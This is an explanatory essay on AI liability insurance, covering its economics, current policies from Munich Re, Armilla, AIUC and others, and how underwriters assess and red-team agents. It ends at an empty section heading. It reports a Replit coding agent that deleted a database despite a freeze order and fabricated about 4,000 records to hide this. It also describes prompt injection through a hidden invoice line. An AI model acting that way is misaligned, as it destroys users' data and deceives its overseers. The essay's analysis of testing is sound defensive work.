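# Insurance for AI Risk as a Price Signal for Safety That Customers Cannot See

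## Why insurance might reveal safety that customers cannot see

Insurance for AI risk pays for losses that AI systems cause, such as a chatbot inventing a discount that its owner must honour, or a coding program deleting a company's records. A few insurers have sold policies written for such losses since 2018, most of them since 2023. Some lawyers, economists and insurers hope that these policies will do more than compensate people, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to find out how likely they are and can charge careful companies less than careless ones. Other scholars expect insurers to do little of this. The disagreement matters most for unobservable safety, the part of a system's safety that customers cannot judge before buying or from ordinary use.

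### Two agents that look alike

Suppose two companies sell AI agents, programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. Both agents read tenants' messages to a property manager and book repairs. They handle ordinary messages about dripping taps equally well. About one message in a thousand is harder because the tenant mentions a smell of gas only in passing, with odd spelling, or in a second language. Agent A files one in a hundred of these harder messages as a routine repair, while Agent B files one in ten that way.

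A property manager who watches a demonstration of fifty messages will probably see no hard ones, and even a trial of 1,000 contains only about one. The chance of misfiling a gas report during that trial is about 10 per cent for agent B and 1 per cent for agent A, so the worse agent makes no such error in roughly nine trials out of ten. A test of 200 gas messages would easily separate the two (A would miss about two, B about twenty). But the manager would have to know to test these messages and pay for the test just to choose one piece of software, so most managers will choose on speed and price.

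Agent A's developer spent money on the hard cases and cannot charge for the result, while a rival that spent the same money on speed gained sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economic theory of product safety and reports that sellers tend to take less care when consumers can see less of it. Competition can make this worse, because developers pay for much of their safety research before the first sale, and a company with a smaller market share has fewer sales from which to recover the cost. Concern for reputation encourages care, but less so as the number of competitors grows. Neighbours injured by a gas explosion never chose an agent, so they could not have protected themselves by shopping carefully. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial stake in the answer, but this part of his argument rests on older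 work by economists who have no such stake.

The example is invented, but real agents do fail in ways that a demonstration would not show. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a working database after its users had told it to freeze all changes. The agent also produced about 4,000 fake records that covered up the deletion. The paper also finds that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, which would widen the gap between what a customer sees in a trial and what happens later.

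### From the insurer's loss to the developer's reward

Customers could ask an independent tester. By some estimates more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom alone sell checks on AI systems, but few if any are accredited by the national body, according to Trout and colleagues. And if a tester wrongly approves agent B, the insurer pays for the explosion and the tester does not.

Some more invented numbers show how this could help. The property manager handles 20,000 messages a year, and a misfiled gas report costs $50,000 on average (most come to nothing, a few are terrible). Agent A then causes expected losses of $10,000 a year and agent B $100,000. The price of a policy, the premium, consists of the expected claims plus a loading for the insurer's costs, uncertainty, capital and profit. With a loading of 40 per cent, the premium is $14,000 for a manager who uses agent A and $140,000 for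 one who uses agent B. The proposed remedy then works as a chain:

1. The insurer bears the loss from misfiled gas reports.
2. So it investigates. It can spread the cost of the 200-message test over every manager it insures. It also sees all their claims: a hundred managers with agent B would produce about 200 misfiled reports a year, where one manager sees two and may hear of neither.
3. Price and conditions come to vary with safety. The insurer charges agent B's users $126,000 more, or insists that a person reread certain messages, or refuses to cover them. Insurers call this work of assessing a risk and setting terms underwriting.
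4. The developer earns something for its care. A manager would now pay up to $126,000 a year more for agent A, and its developer can take that as a higher price or as extra sales.
5. Customers who could never interpret a safety test see that an outsider with money at stake accepts the risk.

Trout thinks insurers have limited room to improve safety when the people a product harms are its buyers, because market pressure already acts on the seller. Step 5 is one of his exceptions. An insurer can vouch for a product more credibly than its maker can, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong.

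Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because someone else pays for the loss. Economists call this effect moral hazard and have generally given it more attention. For example, a manager with full cover might dismiss the employee who double-checks the AI agent's work. Insurers therefore leave part of the loss with the policyholder by setting a deductible, which is the amount the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and a limit, which is the most the policy will pay per claim or in total. With a deductible of $25,000 and a limit of $1 million, the policyholder would pay the first $25,000 of any loss and about $2 million of a $3 million loss, so the manager still has a reason to prevent both small and large losses.

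The insurer also faces adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose the insurer cannot distinguish the two agents, covers equal numbers of managers using each, and charges everyone $77,000. Managers who use agent A and know it is safe will not pay $77,000 to cover an expected loss of $10,000. As they leave, the price for the rest climbs towards $140,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works through a case in which the insurer charges one flat price for all uses of an AI agent. In that case, customers who use agents to process documents or automate web tasks subsidise those who use them for financial operations, by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and then drop out.

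There is also weak evidence of adverse selection among real buyers. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, an insurance-industry research body, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people in six countries who help decide what insurance their companies buy. Heavy users of generative AI, and companies that had already suffered serious failures, were more interested in cover. However, heavy users also have more to insure, and people who express interest in a survey may not buy a policy.

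Insurers also buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, to pass on part of a risk that would be too large to keep. They have a particular reason to buy it for AI, because one defect in an underlying model could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80 per cent of deployments.

Every step in the chain can fail. An insurer has no reason to study losses for which nobody is legally liable, or that its own policy does not cover. Its investigation may reveal little, because the agent it tested in March may run on a different model by June. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, and they expect risk models based on past claims to lag behind the technology. Insurers competing for business may skip careful assessment and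 charge everybody much the same. The discount may go to the property manager and never reach the developer. A customer who hears that an agent "comes with insurance" may not know whether the policy pays ten thousand dollars or ten million, or which failures it covers. Even if every step works, insurance reduces harm on balance only if the extra care it encourages outweighs the moral hazard. Trout calls that surplus a net regulatory effect.

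### Where the idea comes from

The idea that insurers can act as private regulators is older than its application to AI. Its best-known statement is *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012), which builds on earlier work, including Steven Shavell's on insurance and the incentive to take care. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with government agencies and courts on the quality of their information and their incentive to use it. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, they argue that an insurer loses profit when it misprices a risk, whereas an agency that misjudges one bears no such loss. They liken the premium to a tax on expected harm. A regulator typically orders everyone to adopt a precaution, but an insurer can charge more for going without it, so the companies that can adopt it cheaply do so and the others pay the higher premium. They also point to the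 American car insurers that fund an institute to crash-test new cars and publish the ratings, perhaps the closest precedent for showing buyers safety they could not have seen for themselves. Ben-Shahar and Logue did not think that insurers always regulate better than governments, and the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have since argued that most insurers do little to reduce their policyholders' risks.

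Curtis Karnow proposed something similar for AI in 1996. Under his "Turing Registry", developers would submit an agent for certification, and an insurer would quote a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence. Anat Lior, in *Insuring AI* (2022), doubted that any insurer could price so broad a register, and preferred to adapt the policies that businesses already buy. She argued that insurers' usual tools, such as risk-based prices and advice on preventing losses, could each steer AI companies towards safer conduct, but warned that the evidence from other industries did not yet fully support this theory. Faure and Li (2022) discuss a European Parliament resolution that favoured compulsory liability insurance for certain operators of AI. Later proposals address what the insurer should measure. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), for instance, would tie the premium to how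 much independent agency a system has, with higher prices in sensitive fields unless the developer adds safeguards.

### Who can claim against whom

Suppose one of agent B's misfiled messages leads to an explosion. The developer is the company that built the agent, possibly on a model from another company, the model provider. The property manager is the business that deploys the agent, and the tenant is the end customer. A neighbour who is burned is an injured third party, who has no contract with any of them.

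The tenant will usually claim against the property manager. Depending on the country, she may also be able to sue the developer as the maker of a defective product. The neighbour can sue whichever company the law holds responsible, and often has to prove that it was negligent. A manager that has paid damages can try to recover them from the developer, and the developer from the model provider, as far as their contracts allow. Each of these companies may have an insurer. Liability cover pays the policyholder's legal costs and damages when others claim against it, while first-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a wrecked building. A broker helps the business find and negotiate the policy. The reinsurer normally deals only with the insurer, so the tenant and the neighbour would have no reason to know which company it is.

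It matters a lot which of these companies holds the policy. In their Cato Institute account, Ben-Shahar and Logue observe that product liability insurers ask manufacturers how they design, inspect and make their goods, while health insurers do not track which products their policyholders buy. By the same logic, the tenant's health insurer probably won't ask which agent her property manager uses. The manager's liability insurer could ask, and could demand better supervision, but it cannot change the agent. The developer's insurer can press the developer to change it.

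Businesses mostly insure this risk through policies that insurers designed for other risks, and four of these matter most. Their wording varies, but the last column shows the kind of claim each might cover if it doesn't exclude AI.

| Policy | What it ordinarily pays for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries to other people and damage to their property | The tenant and the neighbour sue the property manager |
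| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses when a supplier's technology or service fails | The manager sues the developer over lost rent |
| Cyber | Costs and claims after a hack or data breach | An attacker uses the agent's access to copy tenants' records |
| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Shareholders sue the developer's directors for overstating the agent's safety |

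When such a policy neither expressly covers nor expressly excludes losses from AI, insurers speak of silent AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in silent cover. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are relaxed about this. They expect affirmative AI cover, which names AI losses expressly, to grow out of small beginnings as cyber insurance did, and cyber is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. (This is the same Kenneth Abraham who doubts that insurers make their customers safer. The two views are compatible, since an insurer can pay for a loss without doing anything to prevent it.)

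Silent cover may well compensate the tenant and the neighbour, at least until insurers add exclusions, as some have begun to do. But it does not help agent A's developer, because an insurer that has not asked about AI cannot charge less for the safer agent. Two property managers who differ only in which agent they bought will pay the same premium.

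## AI insurance policies on sale and what they pay for

Munich Re, a German company best known for reinsurance, began to cover AI explicitly in 2018, when it backed a performance guarantee for a fraud-prevention AI model. That made it one of the first insurers to offer AI-specific cover, according to The Insurer's *Affirmative AI insurers expand their offerings*. Few customers bought the policy, called aiSure, in its early years, the insurance journalist Russ Banham reported. Sales rose as more companies adopted machine learning, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a team to sell the policy more widely.

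### How a performance guarantee pays

An online shop choosing a fraud filter has the same problem as the property manager choosing an agent, since a demonstration won't show how many fraudulent orders the filter will miss in a year. The vendor could guarantee a maximum error rate, but a young company's guarantee may be worth little, because a faulty filter will probably fail many customers at once and the company may be unable to compensate them all. Munich Re takes on that liability in return for a premium.

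This is performance cover, which pays when a model misses an agreed, measured standard, with no need to prove negligence. In outline, it works like this:

1. The vendor and the insurer agree on what counts as an error and what rate the vendor will guarantee. At Munich Re, experts examine the model first, and its error rate feeds into the price, as Jia and colleagues describe.
2. The vendor writes the guarantee into its contract with the customer.
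3. The customer uses the model, and one of the parties counts the errors.
4. If there are too many, the vendor compensates the customer and the insurer reimburses the vendor.

In an invented example, the filter makes 50,000 decisions in a year and the vendor has guaranteed an error rate of at most 2 per cent, or 1,000 errors. The shop finds 1,300 errors. The contract sets the cost of each excess error at $400, so the 300 excess errors come to $120,000. After a $25,000 deductible, the insurer pays $95,000. Nobody has to show that the vendor was careless or work out what any single error cost.

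The large number of decisions makes it possible to tell a bad filter from bad luck. A filter with a true error rate of exactly 2 per cent would make between about 940 and 1,060 errors in 19 years out of 20, if its errors were independent. So 1,300 errors mean that the filter has got worse or was never as good as its vendor claimed. If the shop had made only 500 decisions, 2.6 per cent would be 13 errors where it expected 10. A filter that met its guarantee would do at least that badly by chance about one time in five, and the insurer would still have to pay.

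By the same arithmetic, the insurer is mainly pricing the chance that the filter gets worse. With the $25,000 deductible, a filter that stays at 2 per cent costs the insurer only about $100 a year on average. If the insurer sees a 10 per cent chance that the filter will slip to 2.6 per cent, its expected payment rises to about $9,600. If a rival vendor tests and monitors its filter well enough to bring that chance down to 2 per cent, the expected payment is about $2,000. The rival should therefore pay a much lower premium, even though both vendors offer the same guarantee and may give the same demonstration. This is about as close as any product on sale comes to the chain described in the previous section.

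However, it only works for errors that somebody can count. A shop learns about missed fraud when cardholders dispute their payments, and a lender learns that it misjudged a borrower when the repayments stop. Most of the clients listed on *aiSure*, Munich Re's product page, do work of this kind. They include FUGU, which screens online payments, and MKIII, whose model helps credit unions decide on loans. MKIII's cover includes losses from shifts in borrowers' behaviour, which its developer could not have prevented. Barker, another client, values luxury goods used as collateral for loans and pays the difference if a valuation proves wrong. Munich Re describes its AI cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity events" that can add up to a large loss.

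Misfiled gas reports, by contrast, are too rare to noticeably affect the overall error rate. Among 20,000 messages a year, agent B from the previous section misfiles about two gas reports, while agent A misfiles one every five years. That difference changes the overall error rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. An insurer could not distinguish the two agents by guaranteeing that at most 2 per cent of messages would be misfiled, because that guarantee counts a misfiled gas report the same as a misfiled report of a dripping tap. The insurer would have to guarantee performance on gas reports separately and pool results from many property managers to get enough cases.

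By 2023 Munich Re was also selling performance cover to companies that had built AI models for their own use. With no customer guarantee involved, the insurer pays the company directly for losses such as missed revenue or business interruption.

### From guarantees to lawsuits

Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, began by assessing other companies' AI models. In 2023 it joined the Lloyd's Lab, a start-up programme run by Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers called syndicates sell specialist cover. *Armilla AI*, a Lloyd's profile of the company, says that Armilla designed two products there, a warranty for AI products and a liability policy. Armilla launched the warranty first, in late 2023, and The Insurer reports that Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer agreed to bear the losses.

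Vendors could already buy errors and omissions insurance. In *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners explains that the warranty pays if a chatbot strays outside its defined parameters and causes a financial loss, whereas under an ordinary errors and omissions policy the customer would have to sue the vendor first.

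But buyers also wanted protection against being sued. In April 2025 Chaucer (2025) announced a liability policy developed with Armilla, and said it was responding to demand for broader protection than the warranty gave. The policy is for companies in the United States but covers claims from anywhere in the world. It pays legal costs and damages when others make claims over an AI system's false outputs, its decline in accuracy over time, or other departures from how it should behave. Armilla (2025) describes the trigger as underperformance, meaning the AI system failed to perform as intended.

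HSB, a specialty insurer owned by Munich Re, launched its own liability product in March 2026. In its example of such a claim, an employee of an appliance shop asks a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher. The instructions are wrong, and the dishwasher leaks and causes extensive water damage. The customer sues the shop, and the insurer pays for the shop's lawyers and any damages or settlement, up to the policy limit.

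The customer will normally have to show that the instructions caused the leak and that the shop is legally responsible for them. The shop's insurers can then disagree over which of them should pay. The ordinary liability insurer might blame the chatbot and cite an AI exclusion, while the AI insurer might blame the employee for not reading the instructions. Armilla tries to avoid this dispute by having its policy pay before the traditional ones.

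The two kinds of cover give an insurer different reasons to care about safety. Under performance cover, every error above the guaranteed rate costs the insurer money, even if it is too minor for anyone to sue over. A liability insurer loses money only when somebody claims, so it has little reason to care about mistakes that victims never notice. But it does have to worry about rare disasters, such as a gas explosion, which a guaranteed error rate would not capture.

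In January 2026, Armilla (2026) raised its coverage limit to $25 million per organisation and widened its policy. The policy now expressly covers wrong decisions by AI agents, damage they do to other people's property, private data disclosed without a hack, and fines under AI laws where the law allows insurance for them. Armilla calls it an "all risks" policy, but it pays claims that other people make against the buyer and does not cover the buyer's own lost sales.

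Armilla is a managing general agent (a "coverholder" at Lloyd's), which means it designs policies, assesses customers and sets terms while other insurers bear the losses. This complicates the argument that an insurer will investigate well because it pays for its mistakes, since Armilla does the investigating and other insurers pay the claims. Chaucer and the other insurers can presumably withdraw if losses mount, which would leave Armilla with nothing to sell. That gives Armilla a reason to be careful, but a weaker and less immediate one than if it paid the claims itself.

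### More sellers, and different triggers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. It plans to provide insurance, audits and certificates for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports the company's claim that its policies would cover losses of up to $50 million and that "the world's most trusted insurers" backed them. The company did not name the insurers in that claim.

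AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced a first customer in February 2026. ElevenLabs makes AI voice agents that answer calls and book appointments for other businesses. To qualify, its agents went through 5,835 technical tests for a certificate called AIUC-1. In its own account, ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something incorrect, a risk that its business clients can now insure. ElevenLabs names neither the insurer nor the limit, so readers can't tell how much of the promised $50 million backs this policy.

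Testudo, another graduate of the Lloyd's Lab, sells to companies that use generative AI, not companies that build it. Its policy pays for lawsuits over what the AI produces, in cases where general liability insurance may not. Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s* reported that it started with limits of up to $8.5 million for US companies. In March 2026 the insurers Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in bearing the losses, which raised the limit to $9.25 million. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour from a few broad facts about the customer's business, its use of AI and its model supplier. This is far less examination than the thousands of tests behind the ElevenLabs policy. Testudo also scans US court records to see which uses of AI are leading to lawsuits.

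Munich Re's original idea reached more vendors in February 2026 through Mosaic, a specialist insurer. Mosaic sells the cover and assesses customers with technical help from Munich Re. The policy pays up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars when a model misses defined performance standards. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) describes the structure as "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays when a measurement crosses an agreed line, without a lengthy investigation of the loss. For example, a farmer's policy might pay when rainfall falls below a set level. The Mosaic policy doesn't cover outages, data breaches or negligent deployment, which remain under the customer's cyber and errors and omissions policies.

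HSB's product is for smaller businesses and covers injuries, property damage, and claims such as libel or copyright infringement in AI-written marketing. HSB offers it only through other insurers, which will add it to their existing business policies once regulators approve, so a shop might get AI cover without looking for it.

In April 2026 the American insurer Cowbell launched Prime One, a cyber policy for companies with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion (Cowbell, 2026). The policy has limits of up to $10 million and expressly covers AI-related incidents, and Chaucer bears the losses. In November Cowbell announced a separate AI liability policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, on sale from 1 January 2027 according to the National Law Review. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, presents it as a way to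 fill gaps in cyber and general liability policies as exclusions spread.

This second Cowbell policy covers both a company's own losses and claims by others. It would pay for correcting an agent's bad output, for payments the agent misdirected, and for uncontrolled usage charges. An "AI Incident" triggers the cover. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), that includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or failing to stay within established controls. A business that never wrote down what its agent may do could find it harder to show that the agent exceeded its scope. The wording might therefore push small businesses to set limits for their agents, even if Cowbell never tests them.

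Some insurers add AI cover to other policies. Corgi (2026), an insurer for start-ups, sells it as modules that customers add to a technology errors and omissions policy. AXA XL has extended its cyber policy to cover clients' own generative AI projects, including losses from tampered training data and breaches of the European Union's AI Act. In China, the insurer PICC is instead piloting a narrow, separate policy. It pays when a generative AI service infringes someone's copyright, portrait rights or reputation through negligence, if the victim first files a formal claim during the policy period.

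The table compares the main products. Sellers seldom publish their full exclusions, so the last column also lists losses that a policy doesn't cover because of how it works.

| Product and start | Who is insured | What triggers payment | Limit | Assessment | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure, 2018 | Vendors and companies using AI | Model performs worse than agreed | Not published | Experts examine the model; its error rate affects the price | Exclusions not published |
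| Armilla warranty, 2023 | Vendors | Product falls short of its guarantee | Not published | Evaluation by Armilla | Exclusions not published |
| Armilla liability policy, 2025 | Vendors and companies using AI | Others claim over an AI failure | $25 million since January 2026 | Independent certification and a risk report with each policy | Buyer's own lost sales |
| AIUC, 2025 | Companies that sell AI agents | Agent failures, such as wrong information | Up to $50 million claimed | AIUC-1 certificate | Exclusions not published |
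| Testudo, by early 2026 | Companies using generative AI | Others claim over AI outputs | $9.25 million | Broad facts about the business and its AI | Buyer's own losses |
| Mosaic with Munich Re, 2026 | Vendors, chiefly | Model misses a defined standard | 15 million (EUR, USD or CAD) | Review of the model and how customers use its outputs | Outages, data breaches, negligent deployment |
| HSB, 2026 | Small and medium businesses | Lawsuit over the business's use of AI | Not published | Not published | Buyer's own losses |
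| Cowbell AI liability, 2027 | Small and medium businesses using agents | An "AI Incident" | Not published | Not published | Exclusions not published |

The policies from HSB and Cowbell look the most useful for the property manager whose AI agent misfiles a gas report, since both expressly cover bodily injury. Armilla's policy might also pay, because it now includes cover that general liability policies traditionally provide. A performance guarantee on the agent's overall accuracy would pay nothing after an explosion unless the agent had also made enough other mistakes to fall below the guaranteed level.

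### Few figures on sales, and many on demand

None of the announcements and product pages described above includes a premium, the number of policies sold or the total claims paid. Munich Re has sold AI cover for long enough to know whether models that did better on its tests led to fewer claims, and whether their vendors paid less for cover. If it published even rough figures, outsiders could check the main argument for insurance as a price signal. Outsiders currently know that Munich Re uses a model's error rate to set its price, but not whether halving that rate would cut a vendor's premium by 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

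More is known about what customers say they want. The survey by Jia and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, covered 100 businesses each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in February 2025. More than 90 per cent wanted cover for the risks of generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for insurance that included it. They most wanted cover for security breaches, ahead of liability to customers and suppliers. The most popular form of cover was an addition to existing cyber insurance, though over 40 per cent also saw potential in a separate AI policy.

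These figures probably overstate the market. The survey included only people whose companies already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years. Respondents could say yes without paying anything, while aiSure, which companies had to pay for, had few early buyers. An extra 10 per cent also may not buy much. If the property manager spends $50,000 a year on insurance, an extra 10 per cent is $5,000, well below the $14,000 premium for even the safer agent in the invented example.

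More than 60 per cent of medium-sized and large companies in the survey also believed that their current insurance covered generative AI. Some may be right, since much AI risk falls under silent cover, and a company that thinks it is insured has little reason to buy a second policy. Howard Panensky, a lawyer quoted by The Insurer, says competition has made cyber insurance cheap and its terms generous, so a cyber insurer that tries to move AI risks into a separate policy may lose customers to one that doesn't.

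Small firms seem the hardest to sell to. Fewer than 40 per cent of those with under 50 employees would pay 10 per cent more, compared with over 70 per cent of medium-sized and large companies. Yet HSB and Cowbell have designed their newest products for small and medium-sized businesses. HSB has other insurers add the cover to their existing policies, which may be a sensible response because owners don't have to decide that AI needs separate insurance. But it also makes it less likely that anyone will examine a small firm's chatbot.

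Jia and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that AI insurance will be worth $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032, counting both separate policies and additions to existing ones. They add that it may take years to learn which form will prevail.

### Ordinary failures, and limits in the millions

The policies have different triggers, but most cover failures that happen often enough for insurers to count them or that resemble things businesses already get sued for. Examples include a fraud filter that misses too many bad orders, a chatbot that misinforms a customer, and an advertisement that copies someone's photograph. Insurers can measure a filter's errors directly, and they have decades of experience with defective goods and libellous advertising. None of the sellers above claims to have priced a failure that would hurt thousands of people at once.

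The limits fit that choice. According to Testudo's figures, reported by Reinsurance News, settlements in AI lawsuits average around $4 million, so a company with the full $9.25 million from Testudo could pay for two of average size. Testudo sells this cover, so it has an interest in the number. The largest cases far exceed these limits. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate sources to train its models, which is 60 times Armilla's limit and 30 times the most that AIUC has claimed to offer. Jia and colleagues expect insurers to stay reluctant to offer high limits at first, as they were in the early days of cyber insurance.

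Frontier developers such as Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models, are not the usual customers for these policies. Munich Re's published clients specialize in fields like payment fraud and crop planning. Armilla's customers include some large technology platforms, but it mostly describes businesses that put AI into their own products and operations. HSB and Cowbell target firms that use AI built by others.

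Testudo chose to insure companies that use AI rather than the developers of the models. Lewin-Smith told The Insurer that these companies were struggling the most with AI's risks, and that insuring them makes it easier to control how much Testudo could lose at once. An insurer that covers a model's developer could face claims from all of the developer's customers when the model fails. If Testudo insures the customers instead, it can limit how many of its policyholders depend on the same model.

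But these customers, like the property manager, cannot fix the model, so the premiums would affect its developer only if using that model raised them and some customers switched to another. Testudo asks each customer which company supplies its model, so it could already be quoting lower premiums for some developers' models than for others, but it has not published whether it does.

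## How underwriters examine an AI system

Suppose the developer of agent A, the safer of the two repair-booking agents, applies for liability cover. The underwriter, who may never have seen a claim against a similar product, must decide whether to offer cover, on what conditions and at what price. The main steps in this hypothetical application follow what Munich Re, Armilla and AIUC do. Many applicants face much less scrutiny. Testudo, for example, can quote within an hour from a few broad facts.

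### Questions and documents

The underwriter first asks what the agent is for, and rejects some uses outright. Newsmax reported in March 2026 that Armilla avoids applications focused on mental health and anything related to medical diagnostics. Booking repairs falls into neither category, but a tenant may write that the mould in her bedroom is making her ill. The underwriter would therefore want to know whether the agent passes such messages to a person or gives medical advice itself.

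Underwriters next ask how much damage the agent could do before somebody stopped it. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, lists measures that would work well as an underwriter's questionnaire. They include the largest payment an agent can make, the records it can read, how many businesses depend on the same model, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. Detection and reversal time probably matters most for agent A. A gas report misfiled as a routine repair stays hidden until a plumber turns up, unless somebody reads through the day's routine repairs every evening and catches it within a few hours.

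Underwriters need detailed information about an AI agent because it doesn't fit the categories insurers already know. In the Newsmax report, Phil Dawson of Armilla gives the example of a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

The developer then hands over its documents. Armilla checks whether a client's risk management meets international standards. AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is more specific. It requires the developer to name the person who approves a change of model, keep logs of what the agent does, investigate its model supplier, and have a plan for harmful mistakes. AIUC advises against relying on the agent's own explanations of its decisions, since the reasoning that a model displays may not match the steps it took. It prefers records of what the agent received, which tools it used, who approved the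 action and what happened next.

### Error rates that drift

An underwriter assessing an application for performance cover would spend most of the time on test data. Jascha Prosiegel, who led Munich Re's underwriting of AI risks in North America, told a seminar of actuaries in 2023 that the company assesses how the developer defined the business problem, prepared data and trained the model, and how the developer monitors it. Munich Re also reviews the model's results in stress tests and how its performance varies over time and between subsets of cases.

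The subsets matter because an average can hide large differences between them. Suppose the fraud filter from the previous section, with its guaranteed error rate of 2 per cent, errs on 1.5 per cent of domestic orders and 11.5 per cent of foreign ones. If 5 per cent of orders are foreign, the overall rate is 2 per cent. If the shop then starts advertising abroad and foreign orders rise to 30 per cent, the overall rate becomes 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 11.5 = 4.5 per cent, although the filter has not changed. Over 50,000 decisions, that means 2,250 errors instead of 1,000. At $400 for each excess error and with a $25,000 deductible, the insurer owes $475,000.

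In what statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between training and use, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Under concept drift, the right answer changes. A tenant's message that the boiler is clicking might be a routine repair until the manufacturer recalls that boiler, after which the same words describe an emergency. An underwriter can estimate the effect of covariate shift in advance if the developer reports errors separately for each subset of inputs. The effect of concept drift is harder to estimate because the old test data contain answers that may no longer be right. Munich Re's interest in how a developer monitors and updates its model therefore makes sense, because someone has to notice that the right answers have changed.

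Michael von Gablenz, Munich Re's head of AI insurance, said in the Newsmax report that no technical method can fully remove a model's errors, and Prosiegel described the cover as insuring errors above the expected level. So if each vendor guarantees its own usual error rate, a filter that consistently gets 5 per cent of orders wrong may be easier to insure than one that averages 2 per cent but varies between almost none and 8 per cent. Performance cover rewards developers for being predictable, which only partly overlaps with being safe.

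### Simulated attacks and the AIUC-1 standard

Agent A reads messages from strangers, some of whom will try to misuse it. A contractor could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to approve every bill from his company. Planting instructions in text that an agent will read is called prompt injection. Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities before it commits to cover. Insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

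AIUC has published the most about what it requires. AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and in its July 2026 version has about fifty requirements, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Several organisations share the work. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence, which Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says includes production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first accredited auditor, describes the usual order of events, which takes most applicants four to eight weeks:

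1. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's policies, safeguards and testing.
2. AIUC helps the applicant to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with simulated threats, such as prompt injections, attempts to extract private data and attempts to make it misuse its tools.
4. The auditor judges all the evidence against the standard.

AIUC gives the example of testing an agent that can issue refunds. The developer must restrict the agent to approved payment tools, cap the amounts and log each use. A tester then tries to get an unauthorised refund. ElevenLabs, AIUC's first insured customer, says that each simulation is modelled on a real incident and that the results include pass and fail rates for each category of risk.

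The standard requires outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its purpose, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. The standard's guidance also calls for quarterly simulated attacks. A full audit takes place once a year.

Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains that before receiving a certificate, applicants fix the weaknesses that testers find. The standard's guidance tells them to give each finding an owner and a deadline based on its severity, but none of the requirements sets a maximum failure rate. Repairing failures first is a sensible way to improve an agent, but it makes the certificate less useful for pricing, because an agent that failed three tests and one that failed three hundred can both be certified. An underwriter would want the original failure rates, which AIUC has because it runs the tests.

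The testers may also never look for the failure that matters most to agent A. AIUC-1 has no requirement about gas leaks. The developer is told to list the risks suited to its product, and outside experts then test the serious ones. If the developers list missed emergencies, the results will reflect agent A's work on hard messages and agent B's neglect of them. If neither developer thinks of missed emergencies, the agents may look alike to the underwriter, as they did to the property manager.

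Human oversight is also partly up to the applicant. AIUC describes two of the oversight requirements as optional: sending risky outputs to a person for review, and letting users intervene while the agent works. Two certified repair agents could therefore differ on whether a person reviews a message about a strange smell. The underwriter has to ask about oversight separately, and should ask for proof that the reviewer catches errors, since a person who approves 400 messages a day may stop reading them.

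Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The applicant picks which agent to submit and which auditor to pay. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly.

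That reply is partly convincing, because a rating agency didn't have to repay investors when a bond failed. But the Wall Street Journal reports that AIUC has backing from the Lloyd's of London marketplace. Other insurers therefore probably pay much of each loss, as with Armilla. Those insurers have the strongest reason to check whether the tests are strict enough.

### From findings to a quotation

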